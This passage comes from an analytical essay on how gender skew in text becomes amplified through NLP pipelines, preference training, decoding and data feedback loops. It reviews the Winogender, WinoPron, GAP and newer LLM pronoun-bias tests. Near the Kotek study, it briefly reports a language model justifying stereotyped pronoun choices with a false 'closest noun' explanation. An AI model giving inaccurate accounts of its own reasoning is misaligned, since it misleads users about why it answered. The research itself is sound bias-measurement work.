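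Rudinger and colleagues suspected something similar in coreference. They pointed out that when an occupation is rare in its training data, a statistical system can learn to rely heavily on particular pairs of occupation and pronoun, and can then be overconfident on new text. They did not test this by removing features.

Training time also matters. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) studied how gradient descent treats a small group within the training data. They split the total error into majority and minority parts. If the minority is very small, nearly every step that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error, so the model fits the majority first. Bachoc and colleagues call a model that fits only the majority "stereotypical".

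A model with a single adjustable number x shows how this works. The majority's error is x²/2, which is smallest at 0, and the minority's is 0.01 × (x − c)²/2, which is smallest at c. The factor 0.01 reflects the minority's size. The total error is smallest at about 0.01c, very close to the best value for the majority alone. If training starts at −2c with a step size of 0.01, x takes about 525 steps to reach 0, the value that would be best if the minority didn't exist. Closing 99% of the remaining gap between 0 and 0.01c takes about 450 more.

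Large models behave in a similar way. In one image task with a minority of about 3%, the overall magnitude of the parameters differed by only 0.6% between the stereotypical model and the fully trained one, but moving from the first to the second took an average of 469 passes through the training data. In a test on US census records, the minority was women with high incomes, who made up 3% of the examples. The model needed about five times as much training to reach 90% accuracy on them as to reach 90% overall. Stopping when the overall accuracy looked good would have left a model that still did badly on high-earning women. Larger models caught up faster but also needed extra training.

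The theory assumes a severe imbalance. When Bachoc and colleagues made one class of images 80% as large as each of the others, the slow start disappeared. It could therefore matter for a group that makes up 5% of the examples, but there is little reason to expect it at 38.5%.

Neither training effect is needed to explain the zero for managers. The rule-based system in the 2018 test did not learn its rules from examples, yet it also never linked "she" to a manager. The two systems that did learn also took the 5.18% directly from Bergsma and Lin's list. Poor training could have made them rely too much on that figure, but it did not produce it.

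### Preference training and a 51 to 49 split

Training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback can turn a slight majority into a total one, even without an argmax at the end. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question with two possible answers, A and B, where 51% of people prefer A. In the usual reward model, the odds that people prefer A are exp(reward of A − reward of B), so a split of 51 to 49 corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(51/49), or 0.04. If the language model gives answer A with probability q,

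average reward = reward of B + 0.04 × q

The average reward rises steadily with q, so it is highest when the model gives answer A every time. As with the job title, a quantity that changes in a straight line with q is always highest at one end, and a tiny advantage is enough to decide which end. The output therefore leaves out 49% of people's preferences, even though the reward model represents those preferences perfectly.

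In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, meaning the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a weight β multiplied by a measure of how much the probabilities have changed. The best result is then no longer all or nothing:

trained odds of A = starting odds of A × (51/49)^(1/β)

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, a penalty weight of 1 leads to 51% for answer A, which matches the human split. A weight of 0.1 raises this to 60%, and a weight of 0.01 raises it to 98%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose weights between 0.01 and 0.1. At a weight of 0.1, an 80 to 20 preference becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001.

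For example, suppose the two answers are stories about a manager that differ only in the manager's gender, and the starting model writes about a woman 38.5% of the time. The table shows the share of stories about women after training.

| Penalty weight | 51% of raters prefer the woman | 51% of raters prefer the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 1% |

The direction depends entirely on the raters, and a difference of two points between them can matter more than the starting share. Preference training could therefore just as easily turn a minority into a large majority. Slocum and colleagues describe a model that kept returning to the same name and gender when asked repeatedly for a short story about a doctor. In both of the stories they print, the doctor is a woman called Amelia. But raters normally compare whole answers and may not care about a character's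 gender. If they are evenly split and the reward model reflects this, the formula leaves the starting share unchanged.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward. In the 51 to 49 example, the formulas support the second view, because the result is 100 to 0 without any penalty and a stronger penalty brings it closer to an even split.

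The penalty causes a different problem by preserving whatever skew the starting model had. For training with a penalty, Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" to describe cases where the starting model already gives one of the answers a probability near 0. They found that such cases were common when they compared pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, perhaps because answers of different lengths have very different probabilities.

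In theory, a penalty also rules out a true zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer keeps some probability if the starting model gave it any. A model trained with a penalty also does not always end up more lopsided than human opinion. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that whether it does depends on the reward, the starting model and the human answers used for comparison.

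Chatbots usually pick words at random according to the model's probabilities, so a 30% share of female managers would normally stay at about 30% in the output. Always picking the likeliest word (argmax) would reduce it to zero, and other ways of choosing words can also distort it. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave a female manager a probability of 66% but, with its default settings, wrote about a female manager in only 21% of stories.

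Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that rewards variety. With the right weight on variety, the trained shares match the raters' preferences, apart from the influence of the starting model. In their experiments, a lower weight worked best because pushing variety too far made the answers worse. When raters disagree because of noise, though, going with the majority is a sensible way to correct mistakes.

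## How a skew changes as one stage feeds the next

Women's share of managers falls from 38.5% in the workforce to 5.18% in the news. A pipeline stage can lower women's share in this way either by favouring men in every occupation or by favouring whichever gender is already the majority. The two may look the same for managers, but in occupations where most workers are women, the first lowers women's share and the second raises it.

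### Shift and sharpening

A shift lowers (or raises) the female share in every occupation. In its simplest form, it divides the odds of "female" by a constant c:

new odds = old odds / c

The odds that a manager is a woman are 0.385 / 0.615, or 0.626, in the workforce and 0.0518 / 0.9482, or 0.0546, in the news. Dividing the first by the second gives the constant, about 11.5.

Sharpening pushes each occupation's share away from 50%. In its simplest form, it raises the odds to a power k greater than 1:

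new odds = (old odds)^k

When a developer lowers a language model's temperature, odds below 1 get smaller and odds above 1 get larger. Temperature is a setting that divides the model's scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between any two words.

The table applies both operations to three occupations, with c = 11.5 and k = 2.

| Starting share | Shift only | Squaring only | Shift, then squaring | Squaring, then shift |
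|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.5% | 5% | 28% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 61% | 12% | 71% | 2% | 18% |
| 90% | 44% | 99% | 38% | 88% |

The order matters because squaring the odds also squares the effect of any earlier shift. Dividing the odds by 11.5 and then squaring them gives the same result as squaring them first and then dividing by about 130.

Argmax is sharpening with an infinitely large power. Without the shift, it would turn the three shares into 0%, 100% and 100%. The shift puts all three below one half, so argmax returns "male" even for the occupation that is 90% female. It would return "female" only for an occupation with more than 92% women.

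Real text is less uniform than this. For "doctor", the constant is about 7, based on a text share of 9.2% and a 2025 employment share of 41.7%. It would probably be smaller with an employment figure from the time of the news articles.

Data from a single occupation can't distinguish a shift from sharpening, which raises the odds to a power. Raising the odds to the power 6.2 would also take managers from 38.5% to 5.18%. But it would take an occupation at 61% up to 94%, while the shift would take it down to 12%. In the comparison by Rudinger and colleagues, most of the 60 occupations have text shares well below their employment shares. This suggests a shift between employment and text, because sharpening alone would raise the share of every occupation with a female majority.

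With enough occupations, a researcher can estimate both operations at once by taking logarithms:

log(new odds) = k × log(old odds) − log(c)

On a graph of the new log odds against the old, sharpening makes the line steeper and a shift moves it up or down.

A later stage can also undo a shift. If the next component multiplied the odds by 20, managers would go from 5.18% to 52%, and the other two occupations to 73% and 94%. The occupations would keep their ranking, much as they do in the post-trained models that predict women more often than employment figures suggest. However, if a share has already reached zero, multiplying the odds leaves it at zero.

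### From counts to labels in the Stanford system

The oldest of the three programs in the 2018 test shows how a component can turn a percentage into an absolute rule. *Deterministic Coreference Resolution Based on Entity-Centric, Precision-Ranked Rules* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes the program. It first finds the expressions that might refer to something, then groups them in ten passes, starting with the most reliable rules. An early pass links expressions with identical wording, for example, and the tenth deals with most pronouns. Each pass builds on the groups from earlier passes.

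Lee and colleagues' system gets gender from fixed word lists, which they took from Bergsma and Lin's counts and from a second resource by Ji and Lin. The Stanford NLP Group's documentation, *Stanford Deterministic Coreference Resolution System*, shows separate lists for male, female and neutral nouns, with neutral nouns being those people usually refer to as "it". A larger file of gender and number information is also available, but the program doesn't load it by default.

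When the program finds "the manager", it looks up the noun and attaches a gender attribute. If it finds no gender, it sets the attribute to "unknown". In the tenth pass, a pronoun and its antecedent must agree in gender, number and several other attributes, and the antecedent can be at most three sentences away. The value "unknown" agrees with any other value. The program checks the candidates in a fixed order that favours subjects and nearby sentences, and stops at the first one that fits.

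In the earlier example, "The manager told the customer that she would replace the kettle", suppose that "manager" is on the male list and "customer" is on no list. The program checks the manager first. It would link "he" to the manager because the genders don't conflict, but it rejects the manager for "she" and links the pronoun to the customer. If "customer" were also on the male list, the program would find no antecedent for "she" in the sentence.

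Here a mismatch in gender rules the manager out, whereas in the calculation with odds, clear enough context could still link "she" to the manager. The tenth pass also has no rule about who is likely to replace a kettle. In a real example from Rudinger and colleagues, the program linked "he" and "they" to "the surgeon", but not "she".

Neither Lee and colleagues nor the documentation gives the cut-off for how lopsided a noun's counts had to be for it to get a gender. The table shows the effect of several possible cut-offs, ignoring neutral and plural counts.

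| Minimum masculine share for the male list | Noun that is 80% masculine | "Doctor" (90.8% masculine) | "Manager" (94.8% masculine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | Male | Male | Male |
| 90% | Unknown | Male | Male |
| 95% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Applying a cut-off can make a large skew total and remove a smaller one. Any cut-off up to about 94% would put "manager" on the male list, so the exact value matters little for that word, but it matters more for nouns with a smaller skew. With a cut-off of 90%, a noun that is 80% masculine becomes "unknown", and the gender check then treats "he" and "she" alike.

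*A Multi-Pass Sieve for Coreference Resolution*, an earlier description of the program by Raghunathan, Lee and colleagues, explains that missing attributes lead to wrong links, while incorrect attributes block correct ones. A strict cut-off therefore risks more wrong links because it leaves more nouns without a gender, while a loose one blocks more correct links for women in mostly male jobs and men in mostly female ones.

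The program can sometimes recover from a wrong label. In "Susan Reyes, the manager, said she would resign", an early pass uses the grammar to link the name to the job title. Linked expressions share their attributes, even conflicting ones. If the program has labelled "manager" male but recognises "Susan" as a female name, the group is both male and female, so "she" can match it. The sentences in the 2018 test contained no names, so its results probably overstate how often the program would fail to link "she" to a female manager in a news article that names her.

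A developer who looks only at overall accuracy has little reason to examine the gender lists. Lee and colleagues removed each attribute in turn and measured the average of three standard coreference scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing gender lowered the score only from 59.3 to 58.9, while removing number (singular or plural) lowered it to 56.7. They explain that some attributes had smaller effects because their contributions overlap with those of others. They removed gender from names as well as job titles, so the test doesn't show how much the job titles contributed.

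Stanford NLP Group's *Coreference Resolution* notes that users can edit the lists, so correcting an individual noun is easy. The group made newer statistical and neural systems the default in December 2015, so the rule-based program is no longer typical. It is still a useful example because each step is visible.

### Passing on probabilities instead of labels

With a cut-off of two-thirds, a noun that is 70% masculine and one that is 95% masculine both become "male". A later stage can't tell them apart, even with a better rule, unless it uses the original counts or new evidence, such as a name.

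Storing more information is not difficult. Apache OpenNLP's documentation page *Gender* describes a data structure in another coreference toolkit that stores a confidence value with each gender. This adds just one number, but it helps only if later components use it.

Suppose a program passes on a 5.18% probability that the manager is a woman, and a later sentence mentions the manager's maternity leave. If such a sentence is 40 times as likely for a woman as for a man, the odds that the manager is a woman rise from 0.0546 to 2.19, a probability of 69%. A program that passed on only the label "male" and never revised it would still predict "male". Passing on probabilities therefore allows later evidence to change the prediction, although weak evidence still can't overcome such a low starting probability.

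Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) applied this idea to whole pipelines in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*. They modelled the pipeline as a Bayesian network, which describes how the probabilities of uncertain things depend on one another. An exact calculation would have to consider every combination of the stages' outputs. Five stages with ten possible outputs each have 100,000 combinations, and a long sentence can have far more than ten grammatical analyses.

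Finkel and colleagues avoided this by sampling. The first stage draws one output at random according to its probabilities, and each later stage draws its own output based on the one before. After many runs, the system chooses the most common final answer. Sampling improved results in working out who did what to whom in a sentence and in deciding whether one text implies another. They were studying accuracy rather than gender, so their results don't show how much sampling would reduce a gender skew.

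The main drawback is time. Stanford's rule-based program took an average of 3.98 seconds per document on a 2013 laptop, including 3.87 seconds of preparation such as analysing the grammar. Fifty complete runs would take more than three minutes per document. The manager would be a woman in an average of only 2.6 of those runs, and there would be a 7% chance of no such runs at all.

Passing on a short list of the best candidates takes less computation. This works well when the candidates are genders, since there are few of them, but less well when each candidate is a complete analysis of a sentence. The ten most likely analyses might differ only in grammar and all treat the manager as male, so the next stage would not receive the possibility that the manager is a woman.

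The gain in accuracy may also be small. When Lee and colleagues gave their program hand-corrected grammar, parts of speech and name labels instead of automatic ones, its score rose only from 59.3 to 60.9. Passing on probabilities for those inputs would probably help less than correcting them. Giving the program the correct list of expressions to link raised the score much more, to 73.7. However, that list also showed which expressions had a partner somewhere in the text, and finding those is a large part of the task.

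A system that keeps every probability usually still has to give one answer at the end, but it selects that answer after processing all the evidence.

### Fair components in an unfair system

Testing each component separately isn't enough to keep a pipeline from adding a skew. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that components that are fair on their own can form an unfair system.

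Suppose an archive contains articles about 100 female and 100 male managers. One program selects articles for an index, and another decides which articles are detailed enough for a profile. A manager gets a profile only if both programs accept the article. When tested on the whole archive, each program accepts articles about 50 of the women and 50 of the men, so each passes a test for equal acceptance rates.

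| | Accepted by the first program | Accepted by the second program | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Women | 50 | 50 | 0 |

For the men, both programs accept the same 50 articles, but for the women, the second program accepts exactly the articles that the first one rejects. The separate tests don't show this because they measure how many articles each program accepts, not how much the two selections overlap. If the programs' decisions were independent within each group, about 25 men and 25 women would get profiles.

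Dwork and Ilvento also consider components that compete. Suppose an employer bids equally for the attention of men and women, but a shop bids more for women. The shop then wins more of the advertising space shown to women, so women see fewer job advertisements. Similarly, when "she" could refer to either "manager" or "customer", testing the word "manager" alone wouldn't predict which one the system picks.

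Dwork and Ilvento also show that a designer can carefully combine unfair components into a fair system. If one component divides the odds of "female" by 3 and the next multiplies them by 3, the skews cancel out, although each component would fail a test on its own. Their proofs don't show how often such effects occur in practice, so a developer still has to measure the complete pipeline.

### When outputs become training text

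A pipeline's output can also return as training data. If a translation system writes "he" for a female manager and a website publishes the result, a later system may learn from that sentence. Bergsma and Lin's two rounds of counting were a short loop of this kind.

In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Taori and Hashimoto found that when a model's outputs are added to later training data, the growth of a skew depends largely on whether those outputs behave like random samples from the model's training data. If they do, and 38.5% of managers in the training text are women, 38.5% of the managers in the model's output will also be women, and the next training set will be about as balanced as before. If the model exaggerates the majority instead, each round can add to the skew.

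The table compares these cases, starting from human text with a 38.5% female share. Each figure is the female share of the model's output. In the last two columns, the model squares the odds. After the first round, it trains either on its own output alone or on an equal mixture of its latest output and new human text.

| Round | Reproduces the training share | Squares the odds, no new human text | Squares the odds, half human text |
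|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 38.5% | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 2% | 15% |
| 4 | 38.5% | 0.06% | 12% |
| Eventually | 38.5% | 0% | 9% |

New human text stops the decline before it reaches zero. If h is the proportion of human text in each new training set, then once the shares settle,

gap between human text and output = gap between training text and output / h

In the last column, the training text settles at 23.6% women and the output at 8.7%, a gap of about 15 points. Because h is one half, the output ends up twice that, about 30 points, below the human text. With a smaller share of human text, the same 15-point gap would put the output even further below the human text.

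A model that uses argmax would write about no women managers from the first round, however much human text came later. But if half of each new training set were human text, women would still make up about 19% of the managers in it, so a later model that sampled its answers could write about women managers again. Without any human text, the training set would contain no women managers for a later model to learn from.

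Taori and Hashimoto tested their account on image classification, labelling people's roles in photographs, and text generation. In all three, models that behaved more like samplers were more stable. A classifier can behave like a sampler without making random choices. If it has memorised its training examples, it may give each new case the label of a similar example, so its answers can roughly reproduce the share of each label in its training data even though it uses argmax.

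The stable column in the table also assumes unlimited text. With a small training set, a sampler might by chance write about slightly fewer women in one round and slightly more in the next. Without new human text, these changes can accumulate until the text no longer mentions one gender, and a rare group is the most likely to disappear.

A loop can raise a share as well as lower it. If a model multiplied the odds of "female" by 1.5 each round and learned only from its own output, the share of female managers would rise from 38.5% to 83% in five rounds.

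## Tests with sentences that differ only in the pronoun

It is hard to measure how much a program relies on gender from ordinary text, because sentences about women differ from sentences about men in other ways too. Researchers can avoid this by writing pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". If a program picks a different antecedent in each, the pronoun must have caused the change. The 0% figure for managers comes from a test of this kind.

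### The Winogender sentences

Rudinger and colleagues named their test Winogender, after Winograd schemas, which are older puzzles that require knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun refers to. They wrote two sentence templates for each of 60 one-word occupations. Both templates for "paramedic" begin "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". One ends "knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic, and the other ends "was already dead", so "she" is the passenger.

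Each of the 120 templates is used with three pronouns ("she", "he" and "they") and two ways of referring to the other person, either specifically, as in "the passenger", or as "someone". This gives 120 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences. Because each occupation is the right answer in one template and the wrong answer in the other, a program that always chose the occupation would be right exactly half the time.

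Ten online workers judged each sentence, and 94.9% of their 7,200 answers matched the intended ones. By majority vote, they chose the intended answer for 718 of the 720 sentences, and the two exceptions both contained "they". People therefore agree on what the sentences mean, whichever pronoun is used, so if a program gives different answers for the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence, at least one of the answers is wrong.

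### Results for the three systems

The test compared the rule-based Stanford program with a statistical system from 2013 and a neural one from 2016. The output shares in the table can be calculated from the two rows above them.

| | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different answers for "he" and "she" | 68% | 28% | 13% |
| "He" linked to the occupation | 72% | 71% | 87% |
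| "She" linked to the occupation | 29% | 63% | 80% |
| Output share across all occupations | 29% | 47% | 48% |

A perfect system would have 0% in the first row and 50% in the others. All three systems linked "he" to the occupation too often. The rule-based system linked "she" to it too rarely. The other two linked "she" to it too often, though less often than "he".

The neural system looks the fairest, but it may have changed its answer only 13% of the time because it ignored most of the sentence, not because it interpreted it correctly. It chose the occupation most of the time, even though this was the right answer in only half the sentences. On sentences with "he" or "she", the three systems were right 34%, 50% and 46% of the time, so none did better than a program that always chose the occupation.

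The systems often linked "they" to neither person, possibly because they treated the pronoun as plural. The rule-based system linked it to the occupation in only 1% of sentences, the statistical system in 50% and the neural system in 36%.

Rudinger and colleagues also separated out "gotcha" sentences, in which going by the occupation's majority gender leads to the wrong answer. For example, most librarians are women, so a sentence is a gotcha if "he" refers to the librarian or if "she" refers to the person the librarian is helping. Half of the sentences with "he" or "she" are gotchas.

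| System | "She", ordinary | "She", gotcha | "He", ordinary | "He", gotcha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 38.3% | 10.0% | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| Statistical | 50.8% | 45.8% | 61.7% | 40.0% |
| Neural | 50.8% | 36.7% | 49.2% | 46.7% |

Every system was less accurate on gotchas. The rule-based system correctly resolved only 12 of the 120 gotchas with "she". The statistical system lost more accuracy on "he" than on "she", so it made stereotyped errors about men as well.

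### Links with text and employment

For each occupation, Rudinger and colleagues took the percentage of "she" sentences in which a system linked the pronoun to the occupation and subtracted the corresponding percentage for "he" sentences. They then correlated these differences with the occupations' female shares in Bergsma and Lin's counts and in the employment figures.

| Correlation with | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
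|---|---|---|---|
| Text share | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Employment share | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The correlations with text are higher, as expected for systems that used the text counts as input. They also allow a rough check of whether employment affects the predictions only through text. If it does, and the relationships are linear, each system's correlation with employment should equal its correlation with text multiplied by 0.67, the correlation between text and employment. This gives 0.58 for the rule-based system, 0.31 for the statistical one and 0.23 for the neural one.

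The first two are close to the measured values. The neural system follows employment slightly more closely than the text counts would predict, perhaps because it also learned about occupations from word embeddings. But with only 60 occupations, a gap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

The lower correlations for the newer systems don't necessarily mean that their associations were less stereotyped, because coarse occupation scores can hide a weak relationship. Each occupation has only four sentences with "she" and four with "he", so its score can only be a multiple of 25 points. The neural system also gave the same answer for 87% of the pairs, which must have left many occupations with a score of zero.

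### What the zero for managers supports

Three systems each resolved the four sentences with "she", which gives only twelve decisions about female managers. The manager was the right answer in six of them. Those six all come from one template, used once with a specific second person and once with "someone". If that template was hard, all six decisions could have gone wrong for the same reason.

Even six unrelated sentences would leave a lot of uncertainty. A system that linked "she" to the manager in 39% of suitable sentences would have a 5% chance of making no links in six, and one that did so in 5% of sentences would have about a 74% chance. The result is therefore good evidence that these systems often missed female managers, but it doesn't show whether the rate of correct links was zero, 5% or 10%.

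Managers were also an extreme case. Across all occupations, the systems linked "she" to the worker in 29%, 63% and 80% of sentences, which is far from zero. The neural system's failure with managers is the most striking because its overall rate was the highest, at 80%.

The result for managers may be partly luck, because Rudinger and colleagues could choose their example from 60 occupations. Suppose that every occupation had the same average rates, that the three systems made their errors independently, and that the "someone" version of a sentence always got the same answer as the specific version. There would be about a 15% chance that at least one of the 60 had no links from any system. The real chance is higher because the systems shared a gender list and faced the same sentences. The broader finding comes from 240 pairs of sentences, so it doesn't depend on managers. The rule-based system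 changed its answer in about 163 of those pairs.

Rudinger and colleagues write that the test can demonstrate gender bias in a system but can't prove its absence.

### Flaws in the sentences

Six years later, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found several problems with the templates in *WinoPron*. Some pairs differed in more than their endings. In one template a counselor discloses something to a patient, and in its partner the patient discloses something to the counselor, so a program could use word order as a clue. About 17% of the templates also needed other changes to work with "they", such as "was" becoming "were", so those comparisons changed more than the pronoun.

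The original test also mixed pronoun forms. Of its 120 templates, 89 used "he" or "she", 27 used "his" or "her" as possessives, and only 4 used "him" or "her" as objects. Gautam and colleagues wrote a new set of 360 templates, 120 for each form, and added the newer pronoun "xe".

They compared nine systems' F1 scores on the two sets. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. Scores on the new set were 10 points lower on average. The largest version of FLAN-T5, a language model that Google trained to follow instructions, fell from 97.5 to 88.8. Some of the drop comes from harder material rather than corrected flaws, because object pronouns were difficult for every system and "xe" was very difficult for some.

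The form of the pronoun also affected the bias. Gautam and colleagues looked for pairs of templates that a system resolved correctly with one pronoun but not with another. Such a difference suggests that the pronoun caused the error. One version of the coreference system SpanBERT chose the manager too often for "them" and too rarely for "their". In the larger version, no occupation with a bias for or against "she" also had one for or against "her" as an object.

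This further weakens the result for managers, because a single template tests only one form of the pronoun. A system that misses "she" might still find "her". But it doesn't undermine the finding that gender changes the predictions, because the corrected sentences still revealed many errors that depended on the pronoun.

### Sentences from real text

Researchers wrote both sets of sentences by hand, and systems might behave differently on text written for other purposes. For *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) collected 4,454 passages from Wikipedia, half with masculine pronouns and half with feminine ones. Each passage contains two names of the same gender and a pronoun that could refer to either, which gives 8,908 pronoun-name pairs for a system to accept or reject.

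All four systems in the study scored lower on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones. The rule-based Stanford program scored 55.4 on masculine pronouns and 45.5 on feminine ones. A neural system from 2017 had the smallest gap, with scores of 67.2 and 62.2.

Stereotypes about occupations are an unlikely explanation, because the candidates are names and both have the same gender. One possible cause is that fewer than 20% of the gendered pronouns in OntoNotes, the standard training collection, are feminine. However, the Stanford program, which had the widest gap, didn't learn its rules from examples.

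The gender gap also varies with the text, so the gap on one collection is a poor guide to the gap on another. On OntoNotes, the Stanford program did better on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones (53.2 against 47.7), while the 2017 system did much worse on feminine pronouns (51.9 against 68.9).

Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, searched Wikipedia and medical research papers for real sentences about occupations. They wrote 14 grammatical patterns in which a job title and a pronoun usually refer to the same person, and found about 108,000 matches. About 76% of the pronouns were masculine, and sentences whose pronoun matched the occupation's majority gender outnumbered sentences with the opposite pronoun by almost two to one.

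The patterns made mistakes, as Bergsma and Lin's paths did. In a sentence about a physician "who respects her autonomy", one pattern linked "her" to the physician instead of the patient. People who checked a sample of 1,700 sentences judged 85% of the labels correct.

Levy and colleagues tested SpanBERT on sentences that people had checked. It scored 10.2 points higher for masculine pronouns than for feminine ones, and 6.0 points higher when the pronoun matched the occupation's majority gender than when it didn't. The second gap is more relevant here, but with 420 sentences in the smaller group, it is only about twice its standard error. Further training on about 30,000 sentences that went against the majority gender reduced the gaps to 5.8 and 2.9 points and lowered overall accuracy by one point.

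These results support the handwritten tests in one respect, since they show that systems also rely on stereotypes in real sentences. But real sentences don't come in matched pairs. Those about female surgeons may differ from those about male surgeons in length, topic or difficulty, so the gaps can't be attributed to the pronoun alone.

### Questions with no single right answer

Researchers have since adapted these tests for language models, which can answer questions or fill in blanks. The adapted tests look alike, but only some of them have right answers.

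| Task | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| The pronoun is given and the context settles who it is | The paramedic knew it was too late | The same person for "he" and "she" |
| The pronoun is given but could be either person | "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" | That the sentence is ambiguous |
| The pronoun is missing | "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending" | Depends on the purpose, since no single gender is correct |

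In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) wrote 15 ambiguous sentences like the one about the doctor and the nurse, each with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female occupation. They swapped the pronouns and the order of the occupations to make 60 sentences, then asked four language models from 2023 a question about each, such as who was late.

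The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was feminine, and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was masculine. They pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. When asked directly whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the four models mostly agreed that it could.

The models' explanations were unreliable too. One model linked "he" to a professor and "she" to a teaching assistant in otherwise identical sentences. It justified both choices by claiming the pronoun referred to the closest noun.

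Kotek and colleagues conclude that the models amplify stereotypes beyond both public perceptions and employment figures. The answers do show this, but not that the models' underlying probabilities are exaggerated. Based only on the 2025 employment figures for physicians (41.7% women) and registered nurses (87.3%), a program would calculate a 68% probability that "she" refers to the nurse and an 82% probability that "he" refers to the doctor. If it then had to name the more likely person, it would follow the stereotype every time.

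When the sentences included names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models chose the person whose name fitted the pronoun 97% to 99% of the time. A clear clue therefore almost always overrode the stereotype, but subtler clues worked less well. Kapoor and Narayanan, whom Kotek and colleagues cite, found that GPT-4 was wrong on 26% of WinoBias questions whose correct answers went against stereotypes, but only 8% of those whose correct answers followed them.

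In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) replaced the pronouns in the Winogender sentences with blanks. They kept only the templates in which the pronoun refers to the worker and measured the probability that a model would fill the blank with a feminine pronoun. These probabilities correlated with women's share of employment in each occupation at about 0.6 for models of every size.

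This correlation depended heavily on the model's instructions. When Ganguli and colleagues told their largest model to reason about how to avoid gender stereotypes and then do so, the correlation fell to about 0. The model mostly chose "their", and otherwise chose "his" and "her" about equally often. When they gave it the percentage of women in each occupation and told it to use feminine pronouns that often, the correlation rose to nearly 1.

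The prompt included the employment figures, so the second result shows that the model could follow a numerical instruction, not that it knew the figures. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which result is better. A novelist might want an even mix of men and women, while someone simulating a workforce might want the official shares.

Further training on human preferences tended to make a model put all its probability on either masculine or feminine pronouns. This fits the theory that preference training can turn a small advantage into a total one. The extra training had no clear effect on the correlation.

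Researchers disagree about whether models truly "self-correct". *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues from tests of behaviour and internal activity that models aren't morally sensitive and don't use outside feedback effectively. The pronoun results don't depend on who is right, since a model can follow an instruction without any moral understanding.

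### Newer language models

The original sentences are now easy for good language models, as FLAN-T5's score of 97.5 suggests. They have also been public since 2018, so newer models may have seen them in training. Recent studies therefore make the task harder or use the sentences differently.

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) makes WinoBias sentences harder to read by inserting the kinds of errors that language learners make. In one example, a cleaner eats more than a laborer because "he" works harder. The model correctly linked "he" to the cleaner in the error-free version, but usually linked it to the laborer once the errors were added. With "she" and the same errors, it still linked the pronoun to the cleaner. The examples show that a stereotype can return when a sentence becomes harder to read, but they were picked to illustrate the effect and don't show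 how common it is.

A test can also mention more than one person. For example, a text refers to a technician as "they", mentions a customer who "had slept deeply" and calls her "she", then leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun. The right answer is "they", because the text has already used it for the technician. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, report that in earlier work, adding one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no errors.

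Trinley and colleagues looked for the cause inside ten open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. They copied part of a model's internal activity from one text into its processing of another and checked whether the model then chose a different pronoun. They found three competing influences: the pronoun that the text had used for the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the occupation. The three together accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, and none explained it alone.

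The stereotype therefore still has an influence when the text gives the answer, and whether it determines the prediction can depend on the rest of the text. It was also hard to separate from the correct pairing of person and pronoun, since both connect a pronoun to an occupation, so removing it might make a model worse at retrieving the right pronoun. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives some reason for optimism, because switching off features that connect gender with professions improved a model's accuracy on Winogender's gotcha sentences.

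The problem also occurs in German. *GRUFF* (2026), a similar test, found that models linked certain pronouns to occupations even when the articles and nouns indicated a different grammatical gender.

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) question whether isolated sentences are a good guide to a model's behaviour. They turned the WinoPron sentences into fill-in-the-blank sentences and made five open models choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun. Three of the models favoured masculine pronouns, Llama 3.1 slightly favoured feminine ones, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B showed very little overall preference. In four of the five models, the choices correlated with how feminine people consider each role.

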